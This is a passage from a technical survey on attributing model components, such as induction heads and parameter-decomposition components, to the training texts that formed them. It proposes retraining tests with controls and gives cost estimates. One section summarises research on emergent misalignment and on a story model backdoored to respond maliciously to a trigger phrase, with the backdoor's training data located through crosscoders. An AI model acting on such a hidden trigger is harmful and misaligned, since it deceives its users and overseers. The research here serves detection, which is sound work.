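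MDA uses much less compute than retraining. Scoring took 11.6 GPU-hours for the smallest model and 47.3 for the one with 160 million weights. Chen and colleagues also ran it on OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, which took 80 and 384 GPU-hours. The texts it found for these two models, such as tables of months and values or lists of similar search queries, repeated templates and formats more than exact strings. They did not retrain the OLMo-2 models to test whether these texts affect the induction heads.

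### What removing and repeating texts changed

The changes in head formation described earlier were moderate in the smallest model, where head scores shifted by at most about 0.1. In the 160-million-weight model, some heads weakened a lot, including one whose score fell by 0.26, while others grew stronger. A researcher who measured only that head would have overestimated the effect on the mechanism.

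Chen and colleagues also tested whether the patterns matter apart from the specific texts. They gave a language model the 2,000 highest-scoring texts from the 14-million-weight model, had it describe their structure as about 900 patterns, and generated synthetic texts from those patterns. Adding the synthetic texts gave these induction scores at the end of the window:

| Model size | Synthetic texts added | Score without them | Score with them |
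|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

For the largest model, 10,000 texts amount to only about ten training steps. Synthetic texts based on that model's own high-scoring texts raised its score less, to 0.521. All four changes are increases of similar size, though they come without error ranges. They support the idea that induction heads form faster because of a kind of structure that many different texts can supply.

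High-scoring texts were spread evenly through training, with no increase just before the heads appeared. When Chen and colleagues replaced the high-scoring texts from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-scoring texts from earlier or later in training, the head still formed faster than with random replacements, by more than three standard errors. It also kept developing when they blocked the gradients of a random 95% of texts. This may be partly because Adam rescales a smaller gradient back to its usual size. Chen and colleagues conclude that training pushes the model steadily towards induction heads, and that the head appears once enough of this push has accumulated. If this is typical, it would be a mistake to look for a special batch of texts just before a component's onset.

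The interventions also affected in-context learning, the model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions. Chen and colleagues measured it as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the first 50, so a lower score means that the model benefits more from context. In-context learning improved when the interventions strengthened induction heads and got worse when they weakened them. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but allow that other factors could be involved. The experiment changed the heads only indirectly, through the training data, and repetitive text could also improve other parts of the model that use context. The interventions left general language modelling and factual recall almost unchanged, so they didn't make the model better or worse overall.

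MDA leaves out indirect effects. A text that helps build a previous-token head also helps the induction head that relies on it, but MDA doesn't count this when it scores the text's influence on the induction head. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole circuit, but expected this to add too much noise and mix up the two heads.

### Replacing the head with a parameter component

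The simplest way to apply the same idea to a parameter component is to let f be the component's size in the weights. For write and read directions u and v of length 1, this is uᵀWv. Its gradient is the matrix uvᵀ, so the influence score is a projection of the text's loss gradient onto the component, corrected for curvature. If we use S and A directly, without EK-FAC's extra correction, the score at one position is:

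```
influence  =  − (u · S⁻¹e) × (v · A⁻¹x)
```

Without S⁻¹ and A⁻¹, this formula gives a component's growth under plain gradient descent, apart from the learning rate. The inverses give less weight to directions that are common across all texts and more to rare ones.

The correction can change which texts score highest. Consider a model with two weights and a component that lies along the first, so its direction is (1, 0). The curvature and its inverse are:

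```
H  =  [ 2  1 ]        H⁻¹  =  [  1  −1 ]
      [ 1  1 ]                [ −1   2 ]
```

| Text | Loss gradient | Plain projection | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (−0.4, 0) | 0.4 | −(1 × −0.4 − 1 × 0) = 0.4 |
| Second | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | −(1 × −0.2 − 1 × 0.4) = 0.6 |

Plain projection ranks the first text higher, while influence ranks the second higher. The second text pushes the first weight up by only 0.2, but it also pushes the second weight down. The 1s in the corners of H mean that when the second weight falls, a higher first weight fits the rest of the training data better. This adds 0.4 to the second text's score.

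The response takes time, so if training stops soon after the second text, the first weight may have grown by little more than the direct push. Plain projection therefore better describes what a text did during a short window, while influence better estimates where training would end up with more of that text. A large difference between the two would mean that the text acts on the component mainly through other weights.

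The ranking also depends on which weights H covers. If the second weight stays fixed, H shrinks to the single number 2, and the scores become 0.2 and 0.1, which restores the original ranking. MDA can restrict H to one head because a head has thousands of weights that affect one another. Restricting H to a component's single direction would divide every text's score by the same number without changing the ranking, so H should cover at least the whole matrix that contains the component.

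Size doesn't fully measure what a component does. A closer equivalent of MDA's probe would be the increase in loss on chosen texts when the component is removed. This increase is a smooth function of the weights, and its gradient takes about two ordinary gradient computations, one with the component and one without it. Using it instead of size would also attribute influence to training texts that led later layers to use the component. Both versions treat u and v as fixed, so they are most reliable over stretches of training in which the component's direction hardly changes.

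### Why causal importance is a difficult target

Causal importance looks like an even better choice of f. However, it comes from a predictor network that Goodfire trained together with the subcomponents on one checkpoint. We can calculate how this predictor's output would respond to a small change in the model's weights, but this isn't the same as how the output would change if we also refitted the predictor to the new weights.

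The difference is clearest in the last matrix of the last layer. The predictor's inputs are the inputs to the decomposed matrices, and changing the last matrix affects none of them. The gradient of causal importance with respect to that matrix is therefore zero, even if the change makes one of its subcomponents far more important. Changing an earlier matrix affects the predictor's output only through the inputs to later matrices.

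A second problem is that most subcomponents have a causal importance of exactly 0 at most positions, and a tiny change to the weights will usually leave it at 0. Their influence scores would then be zero for every training text. This would affect newly forming components most.

Researchers could refit the decomposition after each change to the training data, but that would take far more compute than an influence function saves, and different random seeds already give quite different decompositions. Gradient-based estimates of a component's effect would avoid refitting, but *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* warns that they are often poor, so a direct removal test seems preferable for now.

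As of October 2026, no published method appears to apply influence functions to APD, SPD or VPD components. Mayner used K-FAC, the approximation on which EK-FAC builds, to group VPD's subcomponents, not to score training texts. Results from attribution applied to other interpretable targets give some idea of what to expect.

### A target that can be refitted

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* also uses a target that has to be fitted to a model, but a much simpler one. The target is the coefficients of a linear regression that uses 75 sparse autoencoder features to predict how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is to refuse a request. Unlike VPD's predictor, these coefficients have an exact formula, so the method can calculate how refitting would change them after a training example has changed the model.

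For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, the researchers simulated one gradient step and measured how it changed the features' activations and the probability of refusal. They didn't use inverse curvature, so the result measures push rather than influence in the sense derived above.

A changed coefficient can be hard to interpret, because it can change even when the model refuses just as readily as before. With one prompt, one feature and no penalty on large coefficients, the coefficient is the refusal score divided by the feature's activation. A refusal score of 4 and an activation of 2 give a coefficient of 2. If a training step raises the activation to 2.5 and leaves the refusal score unchanged, the coefficient falls to 1.6.

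The regression also describes the model poorly. On the three main sets of prompts, it predicted refusals with 67.3%, 63.9% and 69.6% accuracy, while always predicting the more common outcome would have scored 62.6%, 50.0% and 68.0%. The researchers consider the largest positive coefficient in most of their regressions an artefact of the fitting. A training example that changes such a coefficient may not have changed any mechanism for refusing.

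Some individual results were still informative. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog had an unusually strong effect on the feature for violent scenes, as one would expect. It also pushed features for religious and ethnic groups towards refusal and a feature for copyright requests towards compliance. The researchers used such side effects to pick out examples to remove, then fine-tuned the model again. A language model judged the answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

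| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy | Harmful prompts refused | Refusals that were warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 74% | 94.9% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% | 71.9% |
| Examples removed by a numerical rule | 80.0% | 96% | 72.7% |
| Examples removed after human review | 84.0% | 96% | 77.4% |

The numerical rule barely helped, but human review of the flagged examples raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, or nine prompts out of 200. The researchers did not test removing the same number of examples at random, used only one random seed, and drew the prompts for selection and evaluation from overlapping sets. Removing refusals at random might also have made the model less likely to refuse, so the scores may have contributed little.

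### Aiming at a direction in the activations

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) let f be the strength of a chosen direction in a layer's activations, such as a sparse autoencoder feature or a direction that represents a trait. They use EK-FAC for the curvature, as MDA does. The gradient of f covers weights in every layer leading up to the direction, so we can't tell from a high score which mechanism a text changed. A component's size, by contrast, depends on a single matrix.

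Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on insecure code, bad medical advice, biased opinions and wrong solutions to maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They then ranked the examples by their influence on a direction for "evil" or for sycophancy, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and trained again.

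Removing the highest-ranked examples made the models less evil, and removing the lowest-ranked made them more evil. A smaller dataset alone can't explain these opposite effects. On the insecure code dataset, training on the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training only on the highest-ranked examples gave a score roughly ten times as high. For the "evil" trait in the 7-billion-weight model, the method beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

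Two much faster methods sometimes did as well as Concept Influence. One compares the activations on each training example with those on the model's own answer to the same prompt, and measures the difference along the chosen direction. The simpler one measures how far each example's activations point in that direction. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the calculation of the inverse curvature, while the faster methods took 142 and 57 seconds. Comparing with the model's own answers worked best for sycophancy on two datasets. The simpler method sometimes failed entirely when the training subject was far from the trait, as with wrong maths solutions.

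The simplest method also worked best on a real dataset of assistant conversations. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a measure of conversational ability from 38 to 67 and the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of conversations that the method ranked as safest gave the same ability but an evil score of only 0.8. For components, researchers should therefore check whether influence scores, which take more compute, do better than ranking texts by how strongly they activate the component.

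One of Kowal and colleagues' smaller experiments resembles a study of checkpoints. They fine-tuned a 33-million-weight story model to respond maliciously whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. By comparing crosscoders trained before and after, they identified features that seemed to have formed during fine-tuning, without using knowledge of the trigger. They then ranked the training texts by their influence on these features. The ranking separated the malicious texts from the harmless ones well, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. The test was easy, since the malicious texts shared a fixed trigger and had very distinctive responses. Still, it shows that researchers can find a new feature first and then look for its training data, as a component study would.

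### Giving some weights more say

Li and colleagues keep the usual target, the model's loss on a query, but change how much each part of the network counts toward the attribution score. They split the weights into groups, typically one per layer or matrix, and multiply each group's contribution to the score by a learned number. Nobody knows the true attributions, so they start from an existing method's ranking and adjust the numbers to make the highest-scoring examples stand out more from the rest.

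They tested this on GPT-2 small by retraining models on different subsets of the data and comparing the results with the scores' predictions. For EK-FAC, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.18. The three other methods also improved but remained below 0.15. These correlations are low, so anyone applying influence functions to components should expect noisy scores for individual texts and rely more on comparisons between large groups.

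Their experiments with an image generator show that where a gradient falls in the network carries information about what the model learned. They trained the generator on images grouped by subject, style or background, then looked for the training images behind each part of a new picture. With equal group weights, 19.4% of the ten highest-ranked images matched the new picture's subject and 61.8% matched its style. With group weights learned for subjects, subject matches rose to 50.6% and style matches fell to 30.6%. The subjects and styles in the test were not used to learn the group weights.

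Parameter components would be a natural choice of groups, since each should hold something more specific than a whole layer does. But Li and colleagues warn that finer groups could lead to overfitting. They learned their group weights for GPT-2 small from 523 texts, whereas the 67-million-weight model has 9,972 live subcomponents. Components also overlap, so the method would first have to divide each gradient among them, for example by least squares. Because the method starts from an existing ranking, it would also carry over some of that ranking's errors, including any tendency to place texts that merely use a component above those that built it.

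## Testing by retraining whether examples created a component

A high attribution score isn't evidence that a text created a component, but it is a reason to test whether it did. Some attribution methods aren't designed to find what created a component. For example, quanda's *What is Training Data Attribution?* mentions methods that look for training texts the model treats as similar to the one in question. Chen and colleagues say their influence scores don't by themselves imply causation, so they retrained their models. Parameter components need the same kind of test. As of October 2026 nobody appears to have run one, so the procedure below is a proposal.

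### How well influence scores predict retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence scores with the results of retraining in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). Their smallest network had one hidden layer of five neurons, so they could compute the Hessian exactly. They left out training examples, trained for another 7,500 steps from the finished weights, and checked whether the scores ranked the examples in the same order as retraining did. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay but only 0.51 for one trained without it. It fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when they widened a network from 8 to 50 neurons, and it was also lower for deeper networks. For a large image classifier, even the retraining results were noisy.

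Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that influence functions answer a different question from full retraining. They split the mismatch into five parts:

1. Retraining usually starts from random weights, while influence functions describe a change near the finished weights.
2. Damping, the constant added to the curvature, keeps the estimated weights close to the old ones.
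3. Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so further training changes the weights even if nobody removes an example.
4. The formula treats the response to removing an example as a straight line.
5. Computers solve the formula only approximately.

On tasks that included image classification and language modelling, the first three parts caused most of the mismatch, and for most networks the last two were at least ten times smaller. The scores closely matched a quantity that Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. It describes how the weights would change if we removed an example while penalising changes to the weights and to the model's predictions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this interpretation for language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) still relies on it.

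The reply doesn't fully explain the earlier results. For their smallest network, Basu and colleagues retrained from the finished weights and used the exact Hessian, so the first and last parts can't explain the errors there. They blamed the straight-line approximation. Bae and colleagues found that this approximation matters little, although the network without weight decay also needed damping. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the dispute in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) and described the reason for the fragility as unclear.

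Even if the reply is right, it doesn't make influence scores evidence that particular texts created a component. The scores describe a small change that keeps the model close to its present state, whereas preventing a component from forming could change the weights greatly over thousands of steps. The reply does support using the scores to choose which texts to test, but the choice will be rough, since even the improved scores of Li and colleagues predicted the results of retraining poorly.

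### From scores to a test

The test has six steps:

1. Choose a component that recurs when different random seeds decompose the same checkpoint. Before changing any data, fix the matching rule and the thresholds for onset.
2. Score the training texts from the period around onset and select those with the highest scores, such as the top 10%.
3. Return to a checkpoint from before onset. Restore the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights.
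4. Continue training in several versions with the same seed and data order. Leave one version unaltered, remove the selected texts from another, repeat them in a third, and delay them until after the original onset in a fourth.
5. Decompose checkpoints from every version, using the same texts and settings, and match the components.
6. Compare the component's onset, and its size at the same late step.

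Removing a text from the list would move every later text forward. Blocking its gradient, as Chen and colleagues did, keeps the other texts in place but leaves fewer texts in some batches. The controls described below need the same treatment so that they include any effect of smaller batches.

In the smallest model that Chen and colleagues trained, repeating natural texts worked better when they spread the copies over 500 steps than when they inserted them all at once. In their two largest models, repetition lowered the induction score at first, but the induction heads then formed sooner than usual. Someone who measured the model just after the insertion could have concluded that repetition delays the heads.

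Comparing all the versions at the same step also deals with the third part of the mismatch that Bae and colleagues describe. Each version has trained for the same number of steps, so the effect of further training can't be mistaken for an effect of removing the texts.

### Three controls

The first control removes the same number of randomly chosen texts. If this delays the component as much as removing the selected texts does, the delay comes from training on less data.

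The second control removes low-scoring texts that resemble the selected ones in length and vocabulary. Suppose the selected texts are mostly long computer programs. Removing them might delay every component that deals with code, whether or not the scores are informative about the chosen component. Removing low-scoring long programs instead shows how much of the delay comes from removing long programs in general.

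The third control removes texts that scored highly for a different component, to check whether high-scoring texts are important for training in general. That component should have a different function, because similar mechanisms can share training data. When Chen and colleagues added or removed the texts chosen for one induction head, the strength of other induction heads also changed.

A further check uses the texts with the most negative scores, which should hold the component back. Removing them should bring its onset forward.

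Researchers also need to repeat the whole test with several training seeds. They should run the unaltered version at least twice with the same seed, because rounding differences on the graphics processor can change a run even when the seed is the same, as 575-lab found with grokking.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a component K forms at step 2,000 on average in five training runs with different seeds, with a standard deviation of 100 steps between seeds. A second component, L, has a different function and forms at step 3,000. In each run, researchers return to step 1,000 and retrain with 10% of the texts removed from the next 3,000 steps. The table gives averages over the five seeds, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. All the numbers are invented.

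| Texts removed | Onset of K | Onset of L | Size of K at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3.2 |
| Highest scores for K | 2,600 | 3,000 | 3.1 |
| Random | 2,020 | 3,020 | 3.2 |
| Similar length and vocabulary | 2,140 | 3,040 | 3.2 |
| Highest scores for L | 2,040 | 3,700 | 3.2 |

Removing the texts selected for K delays K by 600 steps, six times the standard deviation between seeds. Removing random texts delays it by only 20 steps, well within the normal variation. Removing K's texts doesn't change when L forms, so the removal hasn't slowed learning in general.

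The texts of similar length and vocabulary delay K by 140 steps, so length and vocabulary might explain part of the 600-step delay. The remaining 460 steps need another explanation, such as a particular pattern in the selected texts.

K still reaches almost its full size by step 10,000, so the result supports the claim that the selected texts made K form sooner, but not the claim that K could not form without them. If K had stayed near zero, the second claim would hold for runs of that length with that training data. The researchers would then have to train for longer to find out whether K was only delayed.

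The average can also hide disagreement between seeds. An average delay of 600 steps could come from delays of 550, 580, 600, 620 and 650 steps, or from four delays of 0 and one of 3,000. Each altered run shares a seed with an unaltered one, so the researchers can report the five differences separately.

### The same text at different times

The usual influence function ignores the order of training and gives each text one score. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that a text's influence can peak or change sign when a network moves from one stage of learning to the next.

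The first test used a small linear network that learned the properties of eight living things. The network learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. At first, training on the dog improved the network's predictions about the sparrow, since both are animals. Later, while the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog made those predictions worse. Retraining without the dog produced a similar pattern.

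Lee and colleagues also removed the dog for 100 epochs at a time. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about the cat the most, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. These effects would offset each other in a single score for the whole run, which could make the dog seem unimportant.

They then trained a language model with 3 million weights for 15,000 steps. In different versions, they multiplied the loss on repeated patterns by four during one 500-step window. All versions had the same starting weights and data order.

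| Window with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Steps 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Formed late or failed to become stable |
| Steps 2,000–2,500 | Developed much as usual, but stayed strong for longer |
| Steps 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Formed sooner, as early as step 5,000 instead of about 7,000 |

The same kind of training data therefore had opposite effects at different times. However, the control run gave no tokens extra weight. Without a run that upweighted other tokens in the same windows, we can't tell whether the early harm was specific to repeated patterns. Large updates early in training might disrupt induction heads whatever the data. Since all the runs had the same starting weights, we also can't tell how much the timing varies between seeds.

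These results don't necessarily conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that high-scoring texts from any part of the formation period helped induction heads form. Chen and colleagues varied which part of the period the texts came from but inserted them at a fixed time, while Lee and colleagues varied when the model received the extra training. Texts from any part of the period may work as long as the model receives them at a suitable stage of training.

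For parameter components, researchers could remove the selected texts during several short windows of training instead of one long one. If only removal between steps 1,000 and 1,500 delays a component, the texts matter early, perhaps because they help build something the component needs. Researchers could also delay the texts instead of removing them, which separates the effect of timing from the effect of quantity because the model eventually trains on the same data.

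Choosing the windows requires scores at checkpoints where training is far from finished. Lee and colleagues use a Bayesian influence function, which doesn't require a minimum or an inverse Hessian:

```
influence of z on f  =  − covariance of (loss on z) and f
```

This method estimates how a quantity f would change if a text z had more weight in training. It repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights around a checkpoint, using both training steps and random noise. If f tends to be larger when the loss on z is lower, giving z more weight should increase f. In the experiments, f was the loss on other tokens, but it could also be a component's size. The method takes more computation per query than EK-FAC but doesn't require estimating curvature first, so it suits a study with many checkpoints and relatively few texts.

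### Texts that can replace one another

Suppose 1,000 texts teach the same pattern, and a component forms on time as long as any 200 of them remain. Removing the 100 highest-scoring texts has no effect, and neither does removing 700, but removing 900 delays the component. A researcher who tried only the first removal might conclude that those 100 texts were irrelevant, even though the component depends on having enough texts like them.

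A null result needs a second test that removes more texts. Researchers could remove 1%, 10%, 50% and finally all of the texts that contain the pattern, and compare each run with one that removes an equally large random set. The smallest removal that delays the component's formation would show how redundant the training data is. Any claim that texts created the component would then apply to a group of texts, since no single text made a difference.

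Groups of texts can also interact. Suppose group A contains recipes and group B contains chemistry instructions. The component might need only one of the groups, or it might need both:

| Removed | One group is enough | Both groups are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | No delay | Delay |
| B | No delay | Delay |
| A and B | Delay | The same delay |

Influence scores can't distinguish these cases, because the formula adds up the scores of the texts in a group. If we added up the effects of removing A and B separately, we would predict no delay in the first case and twice the real delay in the second. Researchers can measure the real delay only by removing both groups together. Testing every combination is impractical when there are many groups, so researchers need to use the content of the texts to guess which groups are likely to interact.

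### A mechanism that forms somewhere else

A model retrained without the removed examples may lack the original component but still learn the same behaviour with other weights. In the smallest model that Chen and colleagues retrained, attention heads kept their roles. In the largest, the head that weakened most stopped acting as an induction head, and other heads seemed to take over its role.

Researchers should therefore measure the behaviour as well as the component. If the behaviour appears on time, they should look for a new component with high causal importance on the same inputs. If they find one, the selected texts affected which weights implement the mechanism but did not determine whether the model learned it. If the behaviour and every component with that function appear late, there is much stronger evidence that the texts helped create the mechanism.

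The behaviour can also return through a different algorithm. Researchers could check for this by removing the old component from the unaltered model and the new one from the altered model, then comparing which predictions each removal damages. If the damaged predictions differ, the components probably don't do the same job.

### A decomposition that splits the weights differently

A component can also seem to disappear because VPD has split similar weights differently. Since two decompositions of the same checkpoint differ a lot, one unmatched component in an altered run is very weak evidence that the examples created it.

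The simplest safeguard is to keep the original component's write and read directions, u and v, and calculate uᵀWv at every checkpoint of both the altered and unaltered runs, without a new decomposition. If the two curves are nearly the same, removing the examples probably hasn't affected those weights, even if VPD now finds different components.

This works best when the restart is close to onset, because the runs then share most of their history and are more likely to use the same directions. But by a late restart, the selected texts may have had much of their effect. In the invented example, removing the texts after a restart at step 1,900 might delay K only slightly. Researchers could compare an early restart with a late one to see how much the timing changes the result.

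When researchers decompose the runs, they can apply the same rule they use to decide whether a component has died between two checkpoints, but compare the unaltered run with the altered one.

A measure that doesn't use the decomposition also helps. Chen and colleagues mainly tracked where an induction head attended. As a check, they gave the model a random pattern A B C, followed later by A B, and measured how much the score for C fell when they removed the head. Both measures ranked the altered runs in the same order. The equivalent for a component would be the model's loss on texts that require the mechanism.

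### What the test would cost

The published figures for the 67-million-weight model allow a rough estimate. Its decomposition used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used in training, so training used about 52 billion. A common rule puts the computation for training at six operations per weight per token:

```
6 × 67 million × 52 billion  ≈  2 × 10¹⁹ operations
```

At 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is realistic for an A100 processor, this would take about 58 hours.

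A decomposition takes at least three times as much computation as training the model, even though it uses only a quarter as many tokens. The predictor network has eight times as many weights as the model, so it alone takes about twice the computation of training. Each step also includes at least one pass through the model with random masks and three to find adversarial masks, which together add about as much computation as another training run.

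Suppose the component forms early, so each version needs training only through the first 10% of the full run. The worked example has five versions with five seeds each, for a total of 25 runs. Researchers could use the uᵀWv curves to choose two checkpoints near onset and one late checkpoint, then decompose each with three seeds.

| Part of the test | Calculation | Equivalent training runs | A100 hours |
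|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 25 × 10% | 2.5 | 145 |
| Full decompositions | 25 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 675 | 39,000 |
| Targeted decompositions instead | 7% of the above | 47 | 2,700 |

The targeted figure assumes that Vigouroux and Sharkey's method would take 7% of the computation, as it did for CSS. Scoring the texts takes less computation. Chen and colleagues needed 16.8 GPU-hours to score about a million texts for one head in a 70-million-weight model, so scoring K and L in five runs would take about 170 GPU-hours if a component takes as long to score as a head. Chen and colleagues used about 800 GPU-hours for all the training and evaluation in their project.

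Decomposition takes by far the most compute, so it makes sense to do it last. Researchers could first compare the uᵀWv curves and the model's behaviour in all 25 runs, and decompose the runs only if the selected texts have a larger effect than the controls. If they don't, the test will have used only about 315 GPU-hours plus the first decompositions needed to choose K and L.

The computation needed for retraining grows in proportion to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model with 100 times as many weights, trained on 100 times as many tokens, takes 10,000 times the computation. The computation needed for scoring grows more slowly when scoring covers only one part of the model. Between the smallest and largest models that Chen and colleagues scored, the number of weights increased 500-fold and the GPU-hours increased 33-fold.

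Nobody knows how the compute needed for decomposition grows with model size, because no one seems to have completely decomposed a larger language model. If the predictor stayed eight times as large as the model and used a quarter of the training tokens, each decomposition would still take about as much compute as three training runs. That would rule out the full test for most large models. Fine-tuning is a more realistic place to start, because it takes far fewer steps than pretraining and researchers can restart it many times from the same checkpoint.
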